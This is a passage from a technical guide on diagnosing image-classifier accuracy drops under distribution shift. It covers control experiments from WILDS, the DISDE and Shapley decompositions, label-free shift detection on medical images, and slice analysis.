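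But those two percentages come from different relabelling projects. Shankar and colleagues used one procedure for 1,000 images from each set and found a much smaller difference, 34.4% against 30.0%. If the people who relabelled ImageNet-V2 were more generous, that alone would shrink the accuracy gap. We also can't just add this effect to the one Engstrom and colleagues found, because a cluttered picture may also have a low selection frequency.

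### People as a control

If people can correctly label the images that a model gets wrong, those images contain enough evidence for an answer. Shankar and colleagues tested this by training five people to use all 1,000 ImageNet categories. The five were as accurate on ImageNet-V2 as on ImageNet, while every model was less accurate on ImageNet-V2. On the 590 categories of objects, people were 4 points ahead of the best model on ImageNet and 11 points ahead on ImageNet-V2. Unanswerable images therefore can't explain most of the models' drop in accuracy.

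Crowd workers picked the new pictures less often than the old ones, while trained people did equally well on both. These results are compatible because the tasks were different. The crowd workers had little training and judged whether a picture showed one given category, whereas the trained people chose from the full list and got credit for any valid label. A picture can be unclear enough to lose some crowd workers' votes but still be answerable for someone who knows the categories.

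Human failure is much weaker evidence that an image can't be answered. Vasudevan and colleagues compared the best of the five people with two networks from 2022:

| | Objects | Plants, animals and other organisms | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 99.0% | 95.4% | 97.4% |
| Large network | 98.1% | 97.4% | 97.8% |
| Second network | 98.8% | 98.4% | 98.6% |

The networks beat the person on organisms, so excluding every picture that the person got wrong would have removed answerable questions from the test.

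Human success can mislead too, because people may draw on information from outside the picture. The panel that reviewed ImageNet's mistakes confirmed that a yellow car was a taxi by recognising a bridge behind it and searching for that city's taxis. Volkov and colleagues had a photograph of a snake that could have been either of two nearly identical species, so they traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah and chose the American species. That label is probably right, but it doesn't show that anyone could have named the snake from its appearance. A fair human control gives people who know the categories the same cropped and resized picture that the model receives, without access to a search engine.

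## Control experiments that isolate the effect of a shift

After evaluators have checked the test for faults, they usually measure the effect of a shift by scoring one model on held-out images from the training distribution and on shifted images, then attributing the difference in scores to the shift. But the two sets may differ in difficulty as well as in how familiar they are to the model.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, illustrates this with wheat. Plant breeders use models to find wheat heads, the spikes that hold the grain, in photographs taken from above. A model trained on fields in Europe scored 77.1% on other photographs from the same European sessions, but only 51.2% on fields in North America and Australia. Missed heads and false detections both lower the score. The overseas fields were unfamiliar, but some may also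 have been harder, because wheat grows more densely in some regions and tightly packed heads are difficult to tell apart. A model trained on those fields might also do badly on them.

### Five comparisons

To find out how much a shift costs, an evaluator needs a reference score to set against the ordinary shifted result, which comes from training on familiar data and testing on shifted data. Koh and colleagues define five ways to get one:

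| Comparison | Training data for the reference | Test data for the reference | Held constant | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train-to-train | Familiar | Familiar, held back | The model | Cheap, but the difficulty of the test can change |
| Test-to-test | Shifted | Shifted, held back | The test | Needs as much labelled shifted data as the original training set |
| Mixed-to-test | Familiar and shifted | Shifted, held back | The test, and preferably the amount of training data | Uses up some of the shifted data and requires retraining |
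| Average against worst group | Familiar | All groups together | The model | Needs group labels, and the worst group may simply be harder |
| Random split | Everything, shuffled | Everything, shuffled | The amount of training data | Both the model and the test change |

Only the test-to-test and mixed-to-test comparisons keep the test images the same. Test-to-test isolates the shift better, but Koh and colleagues couldn't use it for any of their ten datasets because the datasets had too few shifted examples. Mixed-to-test needs fewer, and the evaluator usually swaps some familiar training images for shifted ones instead of adding them, since a larger training set might improve performance by itself.

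A train-to-train comparison is still reasonable when familiar and shifted data come from many interchangeable places. For example, if developers randomly choose the test cameras from hundreds of wildlife cameras, they have no particular reason to expect images from the test cameras to be harder.

### Dividing a 20-point drop

Suppose the wildlife classifier gets 90% on its validation photographs and 70% at a second park with the same ten animals. The second park has 2,000 labelled photographs. The developers set aside half of its cameras, which took 1,000 of them, for testing. They put the other 1,000 into the training set in place of 1,000 old ones and retrain. On the reserved photographs the original model gets 70% and the retrained model 82%. The drop then divides like this:

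90 − 70 = (90 − 82) + (82 − 70) = 8 + 12

The model gained twelve points by training on the new park's photographs, so those points came from the shift. The other eight are provisionally attributed to difficulty.

These figures are provisional because 1,000 photographs may not be enough for the model to learn everything about the new park. If 3,000 would have raised the score to 86%, the shift would account for 16 points, leaving 4 for other causes. The developers can check by retraining with 250, 500 and 1,000 new photographs. If accuracy is still rising at 1,000, some of the eight points are probably due to the shift.

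The division can also err in the other direction. If near-identical frames had appeared in both halves, the retrained model could have scored higher by memorising them, so the developers reserved whole cameras.

### Results from the image datasets

Six of the benchmark's ten datasets contain images. The scores come from old networks, so the gaps between the columns are more useful than the scores.

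| Dataset and shift | Measure | Train-to-train | Mixed-to-test | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam: animals, new cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | Not run | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17: tumours, new hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 82.9 | 71.0 |
| RxRx1: treated cells, new laboratory batches | Accuracy | 35.9 | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| GlobalWheat: wheat heads, new continents | Detection accuracy | 77.1 | 63.3 | 49.6 |
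| FMoW: land use from satellites, later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 58.3 | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap: village wealth from satellites, new countries | Correlation, lower of urban and rural | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

(For Camelyon17 and GlobalWheat, the shifted scores are for the same reduced test set as the mixed-to-test ones. On the full sets they are 70.3 and 51.2.)

The control halves the apparent effect of the shift on wheat. The drop is 27.5 points in the plain comparison and 13.7 points when the reference model has also trained on the overseas fields. Only about a quarter of that model's training images came from overseas, so the true effect may be larger than 13.7 points.

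For RxRx1, the control raises the measured effect of the shift from 6.0 to 9.9 points. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to the familiar test set, which contained more of a cell type that the model classifies less accurately. But the laboratory took two pictures of each well of cells, and the mixed-to-test model was trained on one picture from each test well and tested on the other. Some of its 39.8% accuracy may therefore come from recognising the well.

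In the Camelyon17 control, Koh and colleagues added one of the test hospital's ten tissue slides to the training data, roughly 5,000 small images on top of 302,000. Accuracy on the other nine slides rose by almost 12 points, far more than such a small increase in data would normally bring. The retrained model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.8 points across training runs, so they averaged ten runs.

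The iWildCam result is less certain because it has no control. Accuracy fell from 75.7% on familiar cameras to 71.6% on one group of new cameras and 62.7% on another, so the two new groups differed from each other by more than the first differed from the familiar cameras. The drop in macro F1 is more convincing because both new groups scored well below the familiar cameras, at 31.0 and 37.4 compared with 47.0. Macro F1 measures how well a model finds each species without false alarms, then averages over species so that rare ones count as much as common ones. Koh and colleagues expect the drop in macro F1 to remain under a proper control, but they recommend running one.

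Differences in difficulty can hide the effect of a shift as well as exaggerate it. Koh and colleagues also trained a model to list the kinds of objects in driving photographs taken by day and by night. It scored 87.1% on a mixture of both and 89.7% on photographs taken outside daytime hours. Darkness may still have lowered the second score, because those photographs may have been easier in other ways, for instance by showing fewer kinds of objects.

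### Reading the result

If training on shifted data restores accuracy, the likely cause of the drop is missing coverage, meaning that the training data lacked the conditions in the test. Results for individual places are often clearer than the average. These are some of the wheat sessions:

| Session | Shifted | Mixed-to-test |
|---|---|---|
| Saskatoon, Canada | 77.1 | 78.3 |
| Kansas, US, first session | 53.2 | 73.5 |
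| Arizona, US, first session | 17.9 | 48.9 |
| Arizona, US, second session | 16.0 | 34.7 |

Retraining barely raised the model's score on Canadian fields, even though it had never seen one, so an unfamiliar country is not a problem in itself. In Kansas, gaps in the training data explain most of the low score. The Arizona fields combine gaps in the training data with images that are hard in themselves. Retraining helped a great deal there, but the scores stayed low, which Koh and colleagues attribute to harsh contrast and to heads hidden under leaves.

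Retraining can also restore measured accuracy when the error is in the test. Suppose the second park's staff record every coyote as a wolf. A model retrained on their labels will learn the same mistake, and its score will rise even though its answers get worse. Retraining can hide a script that swaps the red and blue channels too, because the model can learn to read the swapped images. In either case, the developers would conclude they needed more data from the park when they only needed to correct the labels or the script. They should check both before they retrain.

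If retraining doesn't help, the cause may be hard images, inconsistent labels or a model with too little capacity to fit both kinds of data at once. Koh and colleagues saw signs of the last two in tasks outside vision. Models that predicted whether pedestrians stopped by New York police had a weapon were less accurate for some racial groups and locations. Training separate models for those groups didn't narrow the differences, so the researchers suspect noisier data, possibly a result of biased policing. In a genetics task, models averaged 62.4 on a precision measure when trained on a single cell type, but only 54.1 when trained on several. A shortage of relevant data can't easily explain that drop. Either the model was too limited or its inputs lacked the information it needed to tell the cell types apart.

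The park could test for limited capacity in the same way, by training a separate model on the new photographs alone. If it beats the mixed model, the mixed model probably lacked the capacity to fit both parks. If it does no better, the park can relabel a sample of the photographs and show the same ones to people who know the animals, to see whether they contain enough evidence to identify them. A small separate model may also do badly because it had too few photographs to learn from, so a poor result is harder to interpret than a good one.

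### Changing one thing at a time

Retraining can show that a new place caused the drop, but not which feature of the place was responsible. Kansas differs from Europe in its wheat varieties, cameras and light. Single-factor controls change one of these and keep everything else the same.

Rendered scenes make it easy to isolate the effect of a shift. *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (2026) uses a virtual house in which a program takes ten pictures from each position, one in the default lighting and nine in different lighting. The researchers made these pictures for training, but the same design would work as a test. If a model names a chair correctly in the default picture and wrongly in another, the lighting is the only possible cause.

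Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026), in *MAPS*, extended the idea to nine factors: four for the camera's position and angle, three for the light and two for the background colour. They collected 2,618 3D models of objects from 560 ImageNet categories. For the main experiment, they took objects from 100 categories and rendered 5,000 images of each. They tested 20 networks and used regression to estimate how strongly each factor affected the results. Regression can separate the factors' effects even when several change at once, because the program sets each factor independently. The camera's distance and height caused the most failures in nearly every network, whatever its accuracy on ImageNet.

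A badly made object could cause failures that look like sensitivity to the scene. Galella and colleagues therefore used a search program to try different scene settings until at least one of three reference networks recognised the object. The search failed for only five objects. These were mostly long, thin things such as trains, which filled too few pixels even at the closest allowed distance. When the camera moved closer, one network recognised all five.

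This check shows only that each object is recognisable in at least one picture. The distance setting runs from 1 to 8, and some failures at the far end may occur because a small object is no longer visible enough for anyone to name. The ranking of factors also depends on the ranges the designers chose, since a factor that varies widely has more chance to cause mistakes.

Real photographs can be paired too. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, compare a model's answers to the same picture before and after a change. They call a right answer that becomes wrong a harmful flip, and a wrong answer that becomes right a correction. The fall in accuracy is the share of harmful flips minus the share of corrections, so only the paired results can show how many of each occurred. If accuracy on 1,000 photographs falls from 90% to 82%, the change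 may have caused 80 harmful flips and no corrections, or 130 harmful flips and 50 corrections.

Physical tests are expensive, so Wei and colleagues looked for a way to choose pictures for them. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures that other researchers had rephotographed from screens and prints under many conditions. They blurred and distorted the originals digitally, then ranked the pictures for each model by the probability it gave the correct label on the distorted versions, lowest first. Averaged over 44 classifiers, the first 20% of pictures accounted for 67% of the failures under mild screen conditions and 45% under mild print conditions. When they ranked the pictures by the model's confidence on the originals instead, the figures were 58% and 36%.

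To distinguish some explanations, a control must also include inputs outside the training range. Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, rendered pairs of spheres from many camera positions and trained simple decoders to infer the viewing direction. One decoder used only measurements of the objects and their shadows, and the others each used the internal features of one of eight vision models. On familiar camera paths, the two kinds of decoder were about equally accurate. At positions far from any training camera, the measurement-based decoder's average error rose to 63 degrees (guessing gives 90), while decoders for seven of the eight models stayed within 8 degrees. The experiment tested what information the features contain, not whether the models classify objects correctly.

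Single-factor tests can miss failures that need two changes at once. The satellite classifier that Koh and colleagues trained on images from before 2013 scored 69.1% on other African images from that period, higher than on those from Europe or Asia. On images from 2016 onwards, it scored 32.3% in Africa, while its accuracy in every other region fell by at most 11 points. Changing only the region would have shown no problem in Africa, and changing only the year would have shown an average drop of 6.7 points. Koh and colleagues also warn that models that perform well under artificial changes don't always do so under real ones.

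### Whether the model had to cover the gap

A successful control shows that a model can learn to close a gap. Whether the model should have closed it depends on the system's intended scope, as with the two parks that used one classifier for different hours. The low score on overseas fields gives a breeder who works only in France no reason to retrain the wheat model. But if a seed company told its customers that the system works on any wheat field, the wheat heads it misses in Kansas are model failures.

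The missed heads in Arizona are also genuine model failures, as long as they are visible enough to count, even though retraining recovered only some of them. If the company can't train the system to find the rest, it should tell its customers that the system doesn't work reliably on such fields.

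## Dividing a performance drop among causes

An evaluator can reweight a model's existing results, without retraining the model, so that some photographs count more than others. This estimates what the score would have been if only one thing about a new park had changed.

### DISDE

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents DISDE, a method that divides a rise in average loss into three terms. Loss is a penalty for each answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the share of answers that are wrong, so an average loss of 0.10 means 90% accuracy.

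Suppose a classifier trained on photographs from one park is used at another. For photographs that look like *x*, let L₀(x) be the model's average loss with the old park's labels, and L₁(x) its average loss with the new park's labels. The model gives *x* the same answer at both parks, but the recorded label may differ.

Between the old park and the new one, two things can change: the mix of photographs and the relation between photographs and labels. An evaluator would like to change one at a time. But L₀ has no value for a kind of photograph that the old park never took. If all its photographs date from daytime, nobody knows how its staff would have labelled infrared ones. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the two relations only over a shared distribution, which consists of the kinds of photograph that are reasonably common at both parks. This gives four averages:

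| | Photographs | Labels | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old park | Old park | 0.10 |
| B | Shared | Old park | 0.16 |
| C | Shared | New park | 0.18 |
| D | New park | New park | 0.30 |

The total rise in loss is D − A, or 0.20. Adding and subtracting B and C doesn't change it, so

D − A = (B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C)

0.20 = 0.06 + 0.02 + 0.12

- **The mix term**, B − A, is 0.06. Photographs that were already hard at the old park have become more common.
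- **The relation term**, C − B, is 0.02. The same kinds of photograph now come with labels that the model matches less often.
- **The unfamiliarity term**, D − C, is 0.12. The new park has photographs that were rare or absent at the old one, and the model does badly on them.

Any of the terms can be negative, since a change may also make the task easier.

### Estimating the shared distribution

With p(x) and q(x) for how common a kind of photograph is at the old and new parks, Cai and colleagues define its share of the shared distribution as proportional to

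p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is zero if either park lacks that kind of photograph, and large only if both have plenty. An invented pair of parks shows how the four averages above could arise:

| Kind of photograph | Share at old park | Mistakes at old park | Share at new park | Mistakes at new park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 75% | 0% | 25% | 2% |
| Dim light | 25% | 40% | 25% | 42% |
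| Infrared | 0% | Unknown | 50% | 38% |

The formula gives 0.1875 for clear photographs, 0.125 for dim ones and zero for infrared. Scaling these values to add up to one gives a shared distribution of 60% clear and 40% dim. On this distribution, the loss is 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16 with the old park's error rates and 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.42 = 0.18 with the new park's.

Real photographs don't come sorted into three kinds, so nobody can look up p(x) and q(x). An auxiliary classifier takes their place:

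1. Take labelled photographs from both parks, leaving out any that the model trained on, and calculate its average loss at each park. These are A and D.
2. Train a second classifier to guess which park a photograph came from, without using the animal labels. Use it only on photographs that it hasn't trained on.
3. Weight each old photograph by its estimated probability of coming from the new park, and each new photograph by its probability of coming from the old one. If one park supplied more photographs, correct the weights for that.
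4. Calculate the weighted average loss for each park. These are B and C.
5. Subtract to get the three terms, then repeat the calculation on random resamples of the data to see how much they vary.

With 1,000 photographs from each of the invented parks, a perfect auxiliary classifier would give clear photographs a 25% chance of coming from the new park, dim ones 50% and infrared ones 100%. Weighting each old-park photograph by that chance gives the 750 clear ones a total weight of 187.5 and the 250 dim ones 125, the same 60–40 split as before.

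Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the mix and unfamiliarity terms is partly arbitrary. In the example, 0.02 of the 0.12 for unfamiliarity comes from dim photographs, even though the old park had plenty of them. This happens because dim photographs make up half of the new park's non-infrared photographs but only 40% of the shared distribution.

The researchers tested DISDE on a model that predicted from census data whether people had a job, using performance drops whose cause they had created. When they trained the model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on everyone, the unfamiliarity term was 17.2 percentage points and the other two were close to zero. When young people were instead overrepresented in training, the unfamiliarity term was still the largest, at 5.2 points, and the mix term was 2.0. Yet reweighting the existing training data raised accuracy from 69%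 to 80%, so a large unfamiliarity term doesn't always mean that developers must collect new data.

DISDE also works only with scores that are averages over individual images, so it can't divide a drop in macro F1, which Koh and colleagues used for wildlife cameras, or in accuracy on the worst group.

### Where unseen categories and label errors end up

DISDE has no separate terms for unseen categories, altered labelling rules or label errors, so their effects end up in the existing three:

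| Cause | Where it shows up |
|---|---|
| An unlisted animal unlike anything at the old park | Unfamiliarity term |
| An unlisted animal that looks like a listed one | Relation term |
| A different labelling rule at the new park | Relation term for familiar photographs, unfamiliarity term for the rest |
| Labelling mistakes only at the new park | Same as for a different rule |
| Equally common labelling mistakes at both parks | Little effect on any term |
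| Labelling mistakes on dim photographs at both parks, when the new park has relatively more of them | Mainly the mix term |

A large relation term is a good reason to check the labels, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. In another of the census tests, Cai and colleagues trained a model on people in West Virginia, leaving education out of its inputs, and tested it in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The relation term accounted for 6.3 of the 8.4 points lost. The labels were correct, but people with the same inputs had different chances of having a job in the two states. Adding education to the inputs raised the model's accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%.

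The same thing can happen with images. A blurred grey shape might usually be a coyote at one park and a wolf at the other. The relation between photograph and label then differs between the parks, even though both label every animal correctly. The underlying cause is prevalence shift, which DISDE can measure if the evaluator divides the data by label instead of appearance.

Changes in the images can also change labelling behaviour. Ianatchkova (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, gives the example of a radiologist who seems to grade images from another hospital differently. The radiologist may be following the same rule, but a different scanner makes the same disease look different. Ianatchkova suggests training a model at each hospital and testing it at the other. If one hospital gives systematically higher grades, the two models should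 make mistakes in opposite directions. Differences between the images can produce similar patterns, so the images need checking too.

Relabelling is a more direct test. The park could mix photographs from both sites that the auxiliary classifier cannot confidently assign to one site, and have the same experts label them all without knowing where each came from. If the relation term disappears with the new labels, the original labels caused it.

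### The satellite experiment

Cai and colleagues also applied DISDE to the satellite images that Koh and colleagues used, with models trained on the older images and tested on the newest ones. They compared standard training with DANN, a method that also uses unlabelled new images. DANN trains a network to produce internal features from which another program can't distinguish old images from new ones. A classifier built on these features is meant to work equally well on both.

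For each network, the auxiliary classifier used the features from the network's own second-to-last layer. These are the losses of accuracy, in percentage points:

| Term | Standard training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Mix | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| Relation | −0.04 | 5.29 |
| Unfamiliarity | 4.62 | 1.49 |
| Total | 7.40 | 7.03 |

DANN greatly reduced the mix and unfamiliarity terms, as its designers intended. But the relation term grew by almost as much, so the total hardly changed. The standard errors are at most 0.4 points, so the difference in the relation terms is too large to be due to chance.

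Both networks used the same images and labels, so a change in labelling can't by itself explain why the relation term is zero for one and 5.29 for the other. Cai and colleagues suggest that making the old and new features indistinguishable may have been the wrong goal. If DANN gives a new kind of building the same features as an old building with a different use, the new building no longer looks unfamiliar, but those features now go with a different label.

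The choice of features can change the answer even for a single model. Suppose the features in the invented parks example describe an animal's outline but not the light, and the outlines are equally common at both parks. The auxiliary classifier then gives every photograph a 50% chance of coming from either park. The shared distribution matches each park's own, so the mix and unfamiliarity terms are zero and the whole rise of 0.20 goes into the relation term. An evaluator might then blame the park's staff for a problem with infrared photographs.

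Too much detail causes the opposite problem. If the features include a park logo in the corner of each photograph, the auxiliary classifier can identify the park every time. Every weight is then zero, and B and C are undefined, because DISDE works only when the two sets of data overlap. When the overlap is small, B and C may depend on a handful of photographs, such as ten out of 1,000 if the other 990 have weights near zero.

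A histogram of the auxiliary classifier's probabilities will show whether this has happened. It's also worth repeating the analysis with several sets of features, for example some from the model and some from a separate network. If the terms change a lot, the evaluator shouldn't base an expensive decision on the results from any one set of features.

### Shapley values

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide a drop with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing out a joint result among the players who produced it. In their version:

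- **The players** are the distributions that may have changed, such as the mix of images, P(x), and the relation between images and labels, P(y|x).
- **A coalition** is any group of these that switches to its new form while the rest stay as they were.
- **The value** of a coalition is the resulting change in the model's performance.

The order of the switches can matter. Suppose 20% of photographs at the old park are dim, and a model gets 5% of the clear ones and 30% of the dim ones wrong. At the new park, 60% of photographs are dim, and staff often mislabel the dim ones, so the model's measured error on them is 50%.

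| What changes | Error rate | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 0 |
| Mix of photographs only | 20% | 10 points |
| Relation to labels only | 14% | 4 points |
| Both | 32% | 22 points |

Changing the mix adds 10 points if it comes first, but 18 if the relation has already changed, because mistakes on dim photographs cost more when there are more of them. The Shapley value averages over the possible orders. With *v* for the value of a coalition,

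contribution of the mix = ½ [v(mix) + v(both) − v(relation)] = ½ (10 + 22 − 4) = 14 points

The same calculation gives the relation 8 points, and the two shares add up to 22. With more players, it averages over every order in which they could join, so the number of coalitions to evaluate grows exponentially.

Nobody has test results from a park where only one of these things changed, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the middle rows by reweighting the old data, again with auxiliary classifiers. If the old park has no infrared photographs, reweighting can't show how the model does on them. The method therefore requires that everything in the new data could also have occurred in the old data, whereas DISDE puts infrared photographs into the unfamiliarity term.

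### The assumed causal graph

The first step is to choose the players, which are the possible causes among which the drop is divided. Zhang and colleagues take them from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The players are P(x) and P(y|x) if the image determines the label, and P(y) and P(x|y) if the label determines the image. The same data and drop can give a different division under each graph, and in general the data can't show which graph is right.

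Medical images can be modeled with the label causing the image, because disease produces the visible signs, or with the image causing the label, because a pathologist reads the image to assign the label. Zhang and colleagues assumed the second direction for the tissue images in Camelyon17. They trained a simple classifier for each of the dataset's five hospitals, tested it at the other four, and attributed most of the lost accuracy to changes in the images. That fits the retraining control, but nobody knows the correct division for this dataset.

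In two other image tests, the cause of the accuracy drop was known. One used ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which a digit's colour matches its label most of the time. When Zhang and colleagues weakened this link in the test data, a network that relied on colour lost accuracy, and the method correctly attributed the whole drop to the weakened link. A network trained not to rely on colour lost almost no accuracy. The results weren't meaningful when they used the wrong players, the overall distributions of colours, labels and images, because the link between colour and label can change completely while each colour stays equally common.

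The other test used computer-generated faces, for which the researchers could change the frequency of attributes such as glasses or lipstick. They changed between one and six mechanisms at random and checked whether the method gave those mechanisms the largest contributions. It found the right one every time when only one had changed, 72% of the right ones when two had, and 85% to 93% when three to six had. The scores for three to six changes partly reflect luck, since picking that many items from a short list will often include right ones by chance. But some changes had no effect on accuracy, and the test counted a miss when the method correctly gave them little weight.

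The estimates also need a lot of data. In a simulation with a single input variable, Zhang and colleagues calculated the exact contribution of the changed relation as 0.169 on their measure of error. With 1,000 samples, the estimate was typically off by about 0.18, more than the contribution itself. With 50,000 samples, it was off by about 0.04. For a park with 1,000 labelled photographs, the result would be a rough guide at best.

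Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, applied the same approach to a harder task, outlining the damage that multiple sclerosis causes in brain scans. They had scans of 53 patients from four centres, outlined by seven people. These are the average contributions to the change in the Dice score, which measures how well two outlines overlap:

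| Experiment | Annotation | Image acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Different annotator | 7.4% ± 8.9% | 1.6% ± 7.1% |
| Different imaging centre | 2.6% ± 5.8% | 6.5% ± 9.1% |

In both experiments, the factor that the researchers meant to change has the larger average. But every spread is wider than its average, so a single comparison between two annotators or centres could easily be misleading. Gordaliza and colleagues also say that the method still needs testing on artificial data with known answers.

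The method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) looks for subgroups with large performance losses, which an average can hide, and then searches for the variables responsible. Before this analysis, an expert chooses the smallest group size and performance loss that would matter in practice.

### When nobody has labelled the new images

DISDE and the Shapley method both need labels for the new images. A hospital may wait weeks for biopsy results before it can label a scan, and it would like a warning sooner. Without labels it can't measure accuracy or test whether the relation between images and labels has changed, as *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) points out. But it can still test whether the images or the model's answers look different from before.

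A two-sample test compares two sets of data and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the observed one. It is applied to a whole batch of images, unlike an OOD detector that scores each image separately. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several such tests for image classifiers, and Roschewitz and colleagues build on two of them.

The output test compares the model's predicted probabilities on the old and new images. For each label, it finds the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. For example, if 60% of the old images but 45% of the new ones have a predicted probability of pneumonia below 0.2, the gap at 0.2 is 15 percentage points.

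The feature test compares the images themselves, after a neural network has turned each one into a list of numbers. It gives every pair of images a similarity that is higher when their lists are closer, then calculates

difference = average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If both sets come from the same population, images should be about as similar across the sets as within them, so the difference between these two similarities should be near zero. To see how large the difference can get by chance, the test pools the images, splits them at random into two sets many times and recalculates the difference each time.

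### Identifying the type of shift

The two tests respond to different changes, and Roschewitz and colleagues use this to tell prevalence shift from covariate shift without any new labels:

1. Run the output test and the feature test on a reference set and the new images, with a stricter threshold to allow for running several tests. If neither finds a difference, stop.
2. Estimate how common each label is among the new images from the model's predictions.
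3. Resample the reference set so that its labels have the estimated frequencies.
4. Repeat the feature test. If the difference has gone, conclude that only prevalence has changed.
5. If the difference remains, conclude that there is a covariate shift and repeat the output test. If the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, prevalence has changed as well. Otherwise, the shift is only in the images.

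The prevalence estimate relies on the model's error rates, which are known from the reference set. As a simplified example, suppose the model flags 80% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones. If it flags 24% of the new patients, the share with the disease, *d*, must satisfy 0.8*d* + 0.1(1 − *d*) = 0.24, which gives 20%. Roschewitz and colleagues use a more elaborate method based on the full predicted probabilities.

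All such estimates assume that images with a given label still look the same. Suppose 10% of patients have the disease, as before, but a new scanner makes the model flag 20% of healthy patients instead of 10%. The model then flags 26% of all patients, and the formula gives a disease rate of 23%. Resampling the reference set to 23% could make the outputs match again, and the procedure would wrongly indicate a prevalence shift.

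A referee raised much the same objection in the published reviews of the paper by Roschewitz and colleagues, writing that without labels it is hard to tell a change in prevalence from a model that generalises poorly. The researchers replied that their procedure also uses image features, because different shifts can change the model's outputs in similar ways. The features can show that a scanner has changed, but they don't correct a bad prevalence estimate.

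### How well the procedure worked

Roschewitz and colleagues tested the procedure on two collections of chest X-rays, one of mammograms and one that combined three sets of retinal photographs. They created shifts by drawing test sets that differed in disease rate, proportion of women, mix of scanners or mix of sources, and repeated each test 200 times.

On mammograms, with 250 exams in the test set, the output test caught only 25% of the scanner shifts. Feature tests caught at least 80%, except when the network that produced the features had random weights. A new scanner can change the look of every image without changing the model's answers very much. On one of the X-ray collections, with 1,000 test images, the two tests had clearly different strengths:

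| Test | Changed disease rate | Changed proportion of women | Changed scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output test | 100% | 5% | 75% |
| Feature test | 65% | 100% | 100% |

Running both together caught nearly all of the shifts. False alarms stayed near the expected 5%, though they were somewhat more common on mammograms.

The feature test also depends on which network supplies the features. A network trained to detect pneumonia may discard anything that doesn't help with that task, including signs of the patient's sex or the scanner. Networks trained without labels keep more of this information, and tests using their features caught an average of 85% of changes in the proportion of women with 250 images. Roschewitz and colleagues note that Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, found feature tests less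 accurate than output tests on retinal images. The choice of network may explain that result.

Identifying the type of shift is harder than detecting one, but the procedure was usually right. It correctly identified prevalence shifts 85% of the time with 500 test images and 95% of the time with 1,000. It correctly identified changes of scanner or source 89% of the time on average with 500 images, or 250 exams for mammograms. When both prevalence and the images had changed, it was right 85% of the time with 1,000 images, with accuracy ranging from 75% for one X-ray collection to 100% for retinal photographs.

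These tests only changed the proportions of scanners and sources already in each collection, so they don't show how the procedure would handle a new make of scanner, where the prevalence estimate is most likely to go wrong. The procedure also can't distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients, since it counts both as covariate shift. Because it has only three categories, it would probably classify an unseen disease as covariate shift too.

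### A shift doesn't have to cause errors

Even a correctly identified shift may contribute little or nothing to a bad score. Suppose the share of night photographs at a park rises from 20% to 22%. With 10,000 photographs from each period, a test would easily detect the change, because large samples make even small differences detectable. But if the model is 90% accurate by day and 80% by night, the change lowers its overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

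Large differences between old and new data can also be harmless. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes four tabular rather than image datasets on which all five standard shift detectors separated old data from new with an AUROC of at least 0.9. Yet on all four, accuracy fell by less than 4.84 points, the study's threshold for harm.

Accuracy can also fall without any change in the images or the model's outputs. If a hospital adopts a stricter definition of a disease, for example, many of the model's answers may become wrong. Neither the output test nor the feature test can detect this.

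Rabanser and colleagues treat detecting a shift and judging its harm as separate problems. They suggest using a classifier that separates old images from new ones to find the images most typical of the shift, so that people can inspect them. Labelling those images shows whether the model fails on the unfamiliar part of the data, but they are too unusual to show how accurate it is overall. To estimate overall accuracy, the hospital needs labels for a random sample. If the model gets 90% of 200 randomly chosen images right, its true accuracy is probably within about four points of 90%, whatever the shift tests found.

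## Slice analysis

Evaluators compare a model's accuracy on different groups of images, called slices, to find which kinds of image it gets wrong. A random sample of labelled images can show only how often the model is wrong. Evaluators can choose the slices before the test, using what they already know about the images, or let an algorithm search for groups with many errors.

### Slices fixed in advance

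The park can split its photographs by camera or time of day, and a hospital can split its scans by the patient's age or sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes splitting by recorded traits as the standard approach in medicine, but notes that it misses traits nobody recorded. Records are often sparse because, as *VISLIX* (2025) points out, structured information about images is hard to obtain.

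A single label can also cover cases that look quite different. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, call this hidden stratification. A radiologist on their team sorted the hip fractures in an X-ray test set by type. The model had detected 98.1% of all 643 fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. This sorting takes a lot of expert time and finds only the types the expert thought to list.

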